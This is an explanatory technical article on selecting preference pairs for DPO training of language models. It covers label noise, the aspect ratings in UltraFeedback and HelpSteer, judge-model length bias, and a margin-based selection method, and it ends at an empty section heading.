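# Selecting preference data for aligning language models, and what fine-grained preference labels add

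## Preference pairs, direct preference optimization and what selection changes

After pretraining, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline harmful requests. Developers then train it to do these things, partly with preference data. Each preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks one as better. Preference data selection means training on a chosen part of this data instead of all of it. Developers leave pairs out, even though labels cost money, because some labels are wrong and many pairs add little to what the others already cover.

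Some datasets also include fine-grained labels, which rate helpfulness, honesty and other aspects of an answer separately. An experiment that selects pairs using these labels and compares the result with training on the full dataset cannot cleanly distinguish the effect of the labels from the effect of selecting pairs at all.

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, counts preference training as one of three methods in this later phase, called post-training. The other two are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose solutions a program can check. Preference training dominated the recipes of 2022 and 2023. Large-scale reinforcement learning became the central method in 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model. In 2026, developers often train many specialist models and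 merge them into one, and they still use preference pairs in the process.

### From one pair to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (for "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ ("loser"). For the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?", one answer might explain that the Moon's orbit changes how much of its sunlit half faces us, while another attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, marks the first as better. The label records only which answer the annotator preferred, not how much better it is or in what respect.

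To learn from orders, developers need a link between the quality of two answers and the chance that one of them wins. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a single number, its reward $r(x,y)$, and sets

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The model assumes that one number per answer is enough, a strong assumption when an answer can be truthful but unhelpful.

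A reward model is a language model with an output layer that produces this number. Developers fit it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for diverging from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training.

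Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the reference model's probability. Let $\beta$ be a positive constant that sets how heavily drift counts. The model that strikes the best balance between reward and drift then has a known form: its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

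$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The term $h(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio: it measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of that answer. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair:

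$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big).$$

The margin $m$ is the scaled difference between the two log-ratios. It measures how much the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the rejected one, has increased since the start of training.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. Training has made the chosen answer about 7.4 times as probable as before and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as probable. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, about 0.55.

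How much this pair changes the model depends on the gradient, the direction and size of the next adjustment to the parameters. For DPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \nabla_\theta\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big].$$

Each update raises the bracketed difference, which moves the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight, which is about 0.43 here. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) write this weight equivalently as one minus the probability that the model gives to the label.

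### What a wrong label does

If the label is reversed, so that the Earth's-shadow answer counts as chosen, the margin for the same model becomes −0.3, the loss rises to about 0.85 and the weight rises to about 0.57. The mislabeled pair therefore produces a larger update than the correctly labeled pair did, and in the wrong direction.

Before the first training step, the model equals its reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. As the model learns to favor the better answer, the weight of a correctly labeled pair shrinks and that of a reversed pair grows. For a margin of size $m$, the reversed pair's weight is $e^m$ times that of the correctly labeled pair.

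| Margin in favor of the better answer | Weight, label correct | Weight, label reversed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly, which are often the ones it can learn most from. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. But a difficult pair with a correct label and an easy pair with a reversed label can have the same negative margin, and DPO then gives them the same weight. *ROPO* (2024), a proposal for noise-tolerant preference training, therefore warns that DPO's weighting may amplify the effect of noise.

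Training on reversed labels makes a model's answers worse. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) reversed a random share of the labels on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, and trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the result. Against the same model trained on the original labels, where 50% would mean parity, its win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier and steeper estimate, in which a 10% rise in reversed labels cut performance by 30%, so the size of the effect depends on the setup.

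Those runs swapped good labels for bad ones and kept the number of pairs fixed, so they don't quite show that a model can improve when it sees less data. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers proved that a flipped pair's influence on DPO never fades to zero, however badly its label contradicts what the model has learned, and designed a loss for which it does. After training with that loss, they ranked the pairs by the probability the model gave each label and treated the lowest as mistakes. In Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains dialogues that crowd workers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, they estimated that about 25% of the pairs were mislabeled. Removing the suspected pairs improved every training method they tried, and plain DPO on the cleaned dataset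 beat their noise-resistant loss on the full one.

The 25% estimate was not checked against known correct labels. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels themselves in a test on film reviews, the same setting of their method estimated only 24%. The improvement after cleaning is better evidence than the percentage. Many of the removed pairs involved harmful requests where both answers supplied the information, so neither deserved to be preferred and annotators ranked them inconsistently. Real errors cluster in this way, and randomly flipping labels in an experiment does not reproduce that pattern.

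Pairs with flipped labels are hard to find. Luo and colleagues calculated that if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even the best possible test based on the true reward difference $d$ between the two answers will misjudge whether the label is flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a difference of 1. Their own method flags labels that contradict the model's margins. In the language-model runs, it caught about 30% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 11–13% of the correct ones. Better detection needs evidence beyond the label and the model being trained. A separate reward model can supply some, and perhaps labels for each aspect can too.

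Some methods handle noisy preference labels by changing the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects it for an assumed overall rate of flipped labels, which developers have to tune, while Luo and colleagues estimate a reliability weight for each pair. Selection instead keeps or discards each pair before the main training run, then applies ordinary DPO to the pairs that remain. This shortens the run and requires no change to the training code, but it loses any useful information in the discarded pairs.

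### Margins, budgets and sources of pairs

Most selection rules need a number for each pair, and the commonest is a margin. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, distinguish two kinds. The external margin comes from a separate reward model $r_{\text{ex}}$:

$$m_{\text{ex}} = r_{\text{ex}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{ex}}(x,y_l).$$

The implicit margin comes from a language model before and after DPO training, as the difference between its log-ratios for the two answers:

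$$m_{\text{im}} = h(y_w) - h(y_l).$$

This is the quantity inside the DPO loss without the factor $\beta$. The pair in the worked example has an implicit margin of 3 by this formula and 0.3 in the loss. Dropping $\beta$ doesn't change how the pairs rank, but it matters when comparing thresholds between papers. A negative margin of either kind means the scoring model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one.

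On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between external and implicit margins. Pairs with high implicit margins had external margins across the whole range, including some that were strongly negative. Implicit margins from Llama models of one and three billion parameters did correlate strongly with each other, so a developer can save compute by calculating them on a small model and using them to pick data for a larger one.

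The selection budget is the share of the dataset kept for training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, write it as $\lambda = |\tilde{D}|/|D|$, where $D$ is the full dataset and $\tilde{D}$ is the chosen subset. A budget of 0.1 on 60,000 pairs keeps 6,000. Deng and colleagues report that training on a budget this small can beat training on the full dataset. Training on a subset changes which pairs the model sees and, if the number of passes over the data stays the same, also reduces the number of training steps. Comparing the subset with a random one of the same size separates these two effects, and a selection rule that can't beat random selection adds no benefit.

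The source of the pairs also matters. Offline data are fixed before training starts. In the original DPO design, the reference model writes the answers, but in practice developers often reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models. Online data come from the model in training. In iterative DPO, the common version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, the best and worst form a new pair, and the cycle repeats. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that this keeps the prompts and answers fresh but leaves the judgments as uncertain as before, and argues that collecting more data is unlikely to fix that. For example, Deng and colleagues found that pairs selected for their large margin under one strong reward model often looked ambiguous under a second one with a similar benchmark score.

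### What "fine-grained" means

Zhang and colleagues use "fine-grained" for a preference under one criterion. If the Moon prompt had asked for a single sentence, and the correct explanation ran to four paragraphs while the wrong one kept to the limit, an annotator would prefer the correct explanation for truthfulness and the wrong one for instruction following. An overall label would record only the annotator's final choice, not this conflict. Aspect labels record both preferences, so a selection rule can check whether they agree.

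Other researchers use "fine-grained" for labels on parts of an answer. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) uses scores for separate segments, and *PORT* (2026) uses weights for single tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. These labels show where a fault is in the text, whereas an aspect label identifies the kind of fault.

### Judge models, AlpacaEval 2 and answer length

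Researchers usually use a judge model, rather than people, to test whether one choice of pairs produced a better model than another. The judge is a strong language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The most common benchmark in this field, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 instructions. The model under test answers each one, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, compares that answer with one it wrote itself. The win rate is the average probability the judge gives to the tested model's answer being better.

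Raw win rates depend heavily on response length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed one line of GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, without any training, to ask for answers that were either as concise or as detailed as possible. Against the model's ordinary answers, the concise version won 22.9% of the time and the detailed version 64.3%.

The length correction uses a regression to predict the judge's verdict from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the difference in length, transformed so that extreme differences add little. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between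 the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction does not address a judge's preference for lists or for its own style.

Newer judges may be less prone to this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them and found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 in every case. GPT-4 Turbo, the standard AlpacaEval 2 judge, was not among them, so the result gives no reason to trust its raw scores. The paper also found that one small judge picked the answer in a given position about 69% of the time, regardless of content. On one benchmark, the judges agreed with human experts 79–85% of the time, but none scored above 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

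Small gains in win rate, such as two points, may also be due to chance. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports a standard error of up to 1.9 points for the raw win rate. The software prints a much smaller error for the length-controlled win rate, at most 0.26 in that paper, but this reflects how well the regression fits and excludes the variation that comes from which 805 prompts are in the benchmark. The paper also uses a different judge from the standard one and cautions against comparing its scores with anyone else's. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran one judge ten times on identical AlpacaEval 2 answers with all deliberate randomness switched off, and 5.3% of the verdicts still flipped. Most of that variation averaged out over the whole benchmark, but about half of the neighboring places in the rankings of ten models were statistically indistinguishable,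 mainly because benchmarks have so few prompts.

Reward models have their own length bias, which comes from the preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, which lets a reward model use length as a stand-in for quality. The bias can also run the other way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and either a short or a padded correct answer. An older model scored the correct answer above the wrong one far more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, overcorrected and penalized padded correct answers. Balancing the lengths in the data also has drawbacks, because some prompts call for a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution*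 cites a test in which balancing lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on such prompts.

When pairs are selected by a reward model's scores, a length bias in the reward model can compound with one in the judge. If the reward model favors length, the pairs with the largest external margins will tend to have long chosen answers. A model trained on those pairs learns to write longer answers, and a judge with the same bias will rate its answers higher. The selection rule can then look successful even if it found no better labels, so the length-controlled win rate is the first number to check in any experiment that filters pairs this way.

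## Datasets that label answers aspect by aspect: UltraFeedback and HelpSteer

Research on selecting preference data gets its aspect labels mainly from two public sources, UltraFeedback and the HelpSteer series of datasets. GPT-4 graded the answers in UltraFeedback, and NVIDIA hired people to grade those in HelpSteer.

UltraFeedback and HelpSteer both appeared in late 2023, a few months after Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) argued for aspect-by-aspect labels in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. People find it hard to compare two long answers with different mixes of faults, so Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark three kinds of fault in a single answer: irrelevant or incoherent passages, claims that the supplied sources did not support, and missing information. They trained one reward model per category. Reinforcement learning with all three models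 produced better answers in every category than the same training on ordinary preferences. Both kinds of labeling took a worker about six minutes per question.

Those labels recorded both the kind of fault and where it occurred in the text. In UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, each answer as a whole gets a rating for each aspect, so the labels indicate the kind of fault but not its location.

### UltraFeedback: four aspects, graded by GPT-4

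For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, ranging from conversations shared by ChatGPT users to trick questions about common misconceptions. For each prompt, they collected one answer from each of four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4 and several seven-billion-parameter models. To make the answers differ more, they also gave each model a randomly drawn principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty.

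GPT-4 then graded every answer in two separate ways. In the first, it rated four aspects from 1 to 5:

- instruction following: whether the answer does the task and respects its restrictions
- truthfulness: whether it fits the facts and the prompt, without inventions
- honesty: whether it expresses doubt where the model lacks knowledge
- helpfulness: whether it is useful, correct and informative

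For each aspect, GPT-4 received a description of what each score means, saw all four answers side by side and wrote a reason for each rating. In the second round, it saw one answer alone, wrote feedback on it as a teacher would, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Because the overall score comes from a different prompt and uses a different scale, it is not a summary of the four aspect ratings.

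The aspects also overlap more than their names suggest. One prompt in the dataset asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 rated the four answers 3, 4, 5 and 5 for instruction following. It marked down the first two, which were also the shortest, for lack of detail, though the user hadn't asked for detail. The instruction-following rating here seems to have measured something closer to helpfulness, or to length, though one example can't establish how common this is.

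To check GPT-4's judgment, Cui and colleagues had three people compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with each person 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the people agreed with one another. With ties allowed, random guessing would agree 33% of the time. The people compared whole answers, so the check supports GPT-4 as an overall judge but didn't test its ratings of the four aspects.

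### HelpSteer: five attributes, graded by people

NVIDIA's researchers distrusted GPT-4's aspect ratings because humans had not validated them, and worried that OpenAI's terms of use restrict which models developers may train on them. For the first version of *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 10,459 prompts, many of which included a long text to summarize or rewrite. A single in-house model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt. About 200 annotators in the United States, who had passed a training course and a test, rated each answer separately on five attributes, from 0 to 4. After quality checks, 37,120 rated answers remained.

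Helpfulness is the overall judgment in HelpSteer, whereas in UltraFeedback it is one of four aspects. HelpSteer's other attributes are correctness (all the relevant facts, without errors), coherence (consistent and clear expression), complexity (how much expertise it would take to write the answer) and verbosity (how much detail it contains). A high rating for complexity or verbosity doesn't necessarily mean a better answer, since the user may have wanted only one sentence, for example. A selection rule that counts how many aspects favor the chosen answer therefore cannot treat these two like the rest.

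*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) took most of its prompts from real conversations and reduced the answers to two per prompt, from two different sources. At least three annotators rated each answer, up from one in the first version, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each annotator rated a prompt's two answers one after the other, which made it easier to score them consistently. The researchers and their contractor threw out about half of the annotations and published 10,681 prompts with two rated answers each.

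### Turning ratings into pairs

Developers have to convert these ratings into pairs before using them for DPO, and the conversion rule can decide which answer wins. In the earlier Moon example, the correct answer took four paragraphs, while the wrong one was a single sentence, as the prompt requested. The ratings below are invented but use UltraFeedback's scales.

| Rating | Correct, four paragraphs | Wrong, one sentence | Chosen under this rule |
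|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 5 | Wrong answer |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 2 | Correct answer |
| Honesty | 4 | 3 | Correct answer |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 | Correct answer |
| Mean of the four | 3.75 | 3.25 | Correct answer |
| Overall score (1–10) | 6 | 7 | Wrong answer |

The overall score could come out this way if GPT-4, reading each answer alone, noticed the missed length limit in one and overlooked the error in the other. The contradiction between the answers is easy to notice when they are read together. Training on the mean teaches the model to prefer the correct explanation, while training on the overall score or on instruction following teaches it to prefer the incorrect one. Labels based on one aspect are still useful, and Zhang and colleagues used them to build their artificial test data from both datasets.

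For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues chose the answer with the higher helpfulness rating and dropped ties. That left 7,221 training pairs and discarded more than a quarter of the available ones. For a later round of DPO on answers from their own model, they ranked answers by a weighted sum of predicted ratings:

$$s = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

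They picked these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Complexity and verbosity have zero weight. The weighted sum can rank answers that tie on helpfulness. For example, if two answers both score 3 for helpfulness, but one scores 4 for correctness and 3 for coherence while the other scores 3 and 4, their sums are 6.5 and 6.15, so the more correct answer ranks higher.

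HelpSteer2's annotators also compared the two answers directly, on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released those comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The comparisons have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But in 45.5% of the pairs with tied helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer, a preference that a five-point scale is too coarse to register. In the researchers' early experiments, pairs derived from ratings also made worse training data for Bradley–Terry reward models than direct comparisons did.

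### The faulty overall scores

Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model from Hugging Face, is probably the best-known model trained on UltraFeedback pairs. Its developers picked the chosen answers by overall score. Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, then sorted these answers by score and read some of the highest-scoring ones. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, some had the maximum overall score of 10 but scathing written feedback. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug and narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

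While work on the original data continued, Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the mean of the four aspect ratings. The old and new rules both relied on GPT-4's judgments of the same four answers, but they chose a different best answer for about half the prompts. Picking at random would have changed the choice for three quarters. Faulty scores can't explain most of the changes, because the 2,000 affected examples would make up only about 3% of the dataset even if each belonged to a different prompt. The rest come from the change of rule, including how each rule breaks ties.

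Argilla used the new pairs to train Notus, which differs from Zephyr only in its preference data. On the original AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model and does not correct for length, Notus won 91.4% of the time and Zephyr 90.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the difference could easily be chance. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions on a ten-point scale, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. Notus averaged 52.9 over seven academic tests and Zephyr averaged 52.2. One of these tests, TruthfulQA, is unreliable for both models because UltraFeedback contains prompts from it.

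Argilla presented Notus as the better model on AlpacaEval, where it scored only slightly higher. But the new pairs both removed the faulty scores and changed the rule for choosing answers, so even a clear win would not have shown that the aspect ratings helped. Argilla acknowledged this and left open which rule would work better once the scores were fixed. More surprisingly, changing half the chosen answers had little effect on the results. Perhaps the two rules mostly disagree about answers of similar quality, or perhaps these benchmarks are not sensitive enough to detect the difference.

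"UltraFeedback" can thus mean several different sets of pairs. Argilla alone published at least three, listed in its *preference datasets for dpo*: one with the rejected answer drawn at random from those not chosen, one without the TruthfulQA prompts, and one that keeps every rejected answer. A random draw sometimes pairs the best answer with the worst and sometimes with a close second, so the gap in quality varies a lot between pairs. Two selection experiments on "UltraFeedback" may have started from quite different pairs.

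### How often the aspects conflict

Whichever answer to the Moon prompt is chosen, the other scores higher on at least one aspect. Zhang and colleagues found explicit conflicts like this in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback's samples. In some of the remaining 70%, neither answer scores higher on every aspect, presumably because answers often tie on a five-point scale.

Their paper formally defines a conflict by comparing the reward for one aspect with a true overall reward, which nobody can observe. Counting conflicts therefore requires a recorded label in place of the true reward, and the count depends on which label that is. Because a change of rule altered half the chosen answers, a count for one version of the pairs may not hold for another.

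Zhang and colleagues attribute conflicts mainly to poor data quality and not to real trade-offs between aspects. Poor data quality must explain some conflicts, as when GPT-4 misreads an answer or counts detail as instruction following. But it can't explain the Moon pair, where the ratings for truthfulness and instruction following are both accurate and still favor different answers. Dropping conflicting pairs cleans the data if most conflicts are errors, but if many are real trade-offs, it removes the examples from which a model could learn what to do when it can't satisfy every demand.

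*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) offers some evidence of trade-offs, though with safety, which UltraFeedback never rated. The researchers rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the dataset's labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, so even they disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. A scorer trained on separate safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time, a little below the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033). The researchers interpret the labels as one particular compromise between helpfulness and safety. They may be right, but Cui and colleagues did not set out to collect safety-related conversations, and a safety scorer has little to go on when a prompt is harmless. Agreement on such prompts would be near 50% even without a trade-off, so only the small shortfall below 50% supports the researchers' interpretation.

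### Are single aspects easier to judge?

One argument for aspect labels is that people can apply a narrow criterion more consistently than a broad one. Zhang and colleagues say that simpler criteria make annotation more consistent. Wu and colleagues found that their workers agreed more on each category of fault than on which of two answers was better, and attributed this to more concrete definitions.

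HelpSteer2 allows a broader test, because several people rated each answer on every attribute. The table gives their agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The last column gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Attribute | Agreement, first annotations | After better guidelines and removal of outliers | Final dataset | Correlation with helpfulness |
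|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

In these data, the claim fails for three of the four attributes. Annotators agreed much less on coherence, complexity and verbosity than on overall helpfulness, though they agreed about as well on correctness. The final figures somewhat overstate agreement on helpfulness, because the researchers removed pairs whose helpfulness ratings were too far apart and did not filter the other attributes this way. But the same gap appears in the first annotations.

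The low agreement comes partly from how kappa is calculated. When nearly all answers get the same rating, kappa can be low even if annotators seldom differ by much. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, because modern models rarely write incoherent text. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.65, about half that of helpfulness, and those for complexity and verbosity were nearly as narrow. So the low figures don't prove that people find coherence hard to judge. Either way, someone selecting data can seldom rely on a coherence rating to distinguish two answers.

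HelpSteer2's annotators agreed at least as well on overall comparisons between two answers as on ratings of single attributes. Before any filtering, Wang and colleagues measured agreement of 0.489 on which answer was better and by how much, slightly above the first-round figure for every attribute in the table. The small lead means little because the scales differ, but Wu and colleagues saw the opposite. Their workers had a source text to check each claim against, while HelpSteer2's annotators had to decide how much expertise an answer displays. Making a criterion concrete probably improves agreement more than making it narrow.

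Correctness is the only attribute that people judged as reliably as helpfulness, but it can add little to an overall label because the two ratings are almost the same. Their correlation is 0.943, so either one accounts for 89% of the variation in the other. The attributes that carry separate information have noisier labels, and two of them don't measure quality. The overlap was smaller in the first HelpSteer, where helpfulness had a correlation of 0.853 with correctness and 0.635 with coherence, and the four other attributes together explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that as models became uniformly coherent, factual errors came to decide which answer is more helpful. Some of the overlap may also arise because the same person gives all five ratings at once and marks an answer that makes a good impression highly on all of them.

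### What HelpSteer3 kept and dropped

Both groups tested whether aspect ratings make better reward models, and they got opposite results. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and three other datasets, once with the mean of the aspect ratings and once with the overall scores. Across four sets of human preferences, the version with aspect ratings predicted the preferred answer 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the version with overall scores. About three quarters of that gap came from a single test set. The researchers suggested that rating aspects separately may be more precise, or that GPT-4 may have graded aspects more evenly because it saw all four answers together. Faulty overall scores could also explain the gap, if they were still in the training data.

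NVIDIA's comparison avoids most of these complications because the same annotators gave all the ratings in the same session. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another to predict helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the five-attribute model scored 92.4. The difference is small, but the four extra ratings per answer did not improve the overall score.

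The next release, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has no aspect ratings. Annotators say which of two answers is better overall, from "slightly better" to "much better", and explain why in one or two sentences. As before, three to five people judge each pair, and the researchers keep the three judgments that agree most and drop pairs on which even those are far apart. After this filtering, agreement was 0.890. The money went into breadth and expertise instead. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as HelpSteer2-Preference. Software engineers judged code, degree holders judged science questions, and fluent speakers judged 13 languages besides English.

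The instructions to HelpSteer3's annotators still include separate criteria. Those who judge code, for instance, have to consider whether it has enough comments and follows an established style, a modest step toward the checklists that other researchers write for each prompt. But the dataset no longer includes a score for each criterion. Selecting its pairs by aspect requires extracting the aspects from the annotators' written reasons or having a model rate the answers again.

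## Selecting pairs by reward margin: one tenth of UltraFeedback

Developers can select preference data without aspect ratings by ranking pairs by external or implicit reward margin and keeping those with the largest margins. Deng and colleagues tried this on UltraFeedback and two other datasets, and concluded that a well-chosen tenth of UltraFeedback trains a better chat model than the whole dataset. They used only overall labels, so their results are a natural baseline for any method that selects pairs with aspect labels.

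### Why noise shrinks the learned preferences

Deng and colleagues start from a simplified, linear reward. A list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$ describes a prompt and an answer, and the true reward is the weighted sum $\langle \phi(x,y), \omega^* \rangle$, where $\omega^*$ contains the weights. If $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in features between the better and the worse answer, the true margin is $\langle \Delta\phi, \omega^* \rangle$. Annotators judge this margin with an error $\zeta$, so they choose the better answer with probability

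$$\sigma\big(\langle \Delta\phi, \omega^* \rangle + \zeta\big).$$

The model is trained on the labels but has no access to the errors. Suppose the true margin is 2. Without errors, annotators would choose the better answer 88% of the time. If the error is +1 for half the judgments and −1 for the other half, they choose it 95% of the time in the first half and 73% in the second, or 84% on average. A margin of about 1.67 best fits that average, so the model learns a weaker preference than the true one. The errors don't cancel because the sigmoid flattens as it approaches 100%, so an error in favor of the better answer adds only 7 percentage points, while one against it removes 15.

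Deng and colleagues call this effect parameter shrinkage. In the extreme case, the errors are so large that each label is as likely to be wrong as right, and the best-fitting weights are close to zero.

The derivation assumes that errors average zero and are small relative to the true margin. The second assumption often fails in real data. Deng and colleagues found that the measured margins in all three of their datasets cluster around zero, where even a small error can reverse a label.

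Keeping only large-margin pairs pushes the weights the other way, an effect the researchers call parameter inflation. Errors seldom reverse a large margin, so the selected pairs contain fewer wrong labels. But the measured margins include errors, so selecting the largest favors pairs whose error happens to support the chosen answer. Their labels look more decisive than the true rewards justify, which inflates the learned weights. This inflation offsets the opposite bias, but Deng and colleagues don't calculate when the two cancel, so a developer can't use the theory to decide whether to keep 10% of the pairs or 40%.

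Inflation can also be excessive. If the data are separable, meaning that some set of weights ranks the chosen answer first in every pair, scaling up those weights always lowers the loss, so they can grow without limit. The researchers therefore consider regularization or early stopping essential.

### How BeeS combines two margins

The version of the paper published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, calls the selection method BeeS. An early version calls it DM-MUL and compares it with DM-ADD, a simpler variant that adds the two margins.

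To get implicit margins, the researchers used DPO to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model that could already follow instructions on 2,000 random pairs, then scored every pair in the full dataset with it. The external margins came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the best reward model of its size on RewardBench at the time.

BeeS converts each margin $m$ to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(m) = \frac{\min(\max(m, M_1), M_2) - M_1}{M_2 - M_1}.$$

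The lower limit $M_1$ is −2. The upper limit $M_2$ depends on the dataset and is high enough that very few pairs have a larger margin. If $M_2$ were 8, margins of 7, 5 and 0 would become 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Deng and colleagues call these numbers probabilities, but a margin of zero should mean a 50% chance that the label is right, not 20%, so it is safer to treat them as scores for ranking pairs.

BeeS then combines the external score $p_{\text{ex}}$ and the implicit score $p_{\text{im}}$ with a Bayesian formula:

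$$p = \frac{p_{\text{ex}}\, p_{\text{im}}}{p_{\text{ex}}\, p_{\text{im}} + (1-p_{\text{ex}})(1-p_{\text{im}})}.$$

This amounts to multiplying odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, so together they give odds of 2.25 to 1, or a combined score of about 0.69. Two scores of 0.7 give odds of 5.4 to 1, or about 0.84. A pair with moderate support from both sources therefore ranks above a pair with strong support from one source and little from the other. A margin of −2 or lower from either source gives a score of zero and practically rules the pair out. BeeS keeps the highest-ranked pairs, and developers can use them to train any model.

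The formula treats the two margins as independent evidence about the label. Their weak correlation makes independence more plausible, but it could also mean that one margin measures quality poorly, since two accurate measures of the same quality should correlate. Training on the selected pairs is a more direct test.

### Two thousand pairs on three datasets

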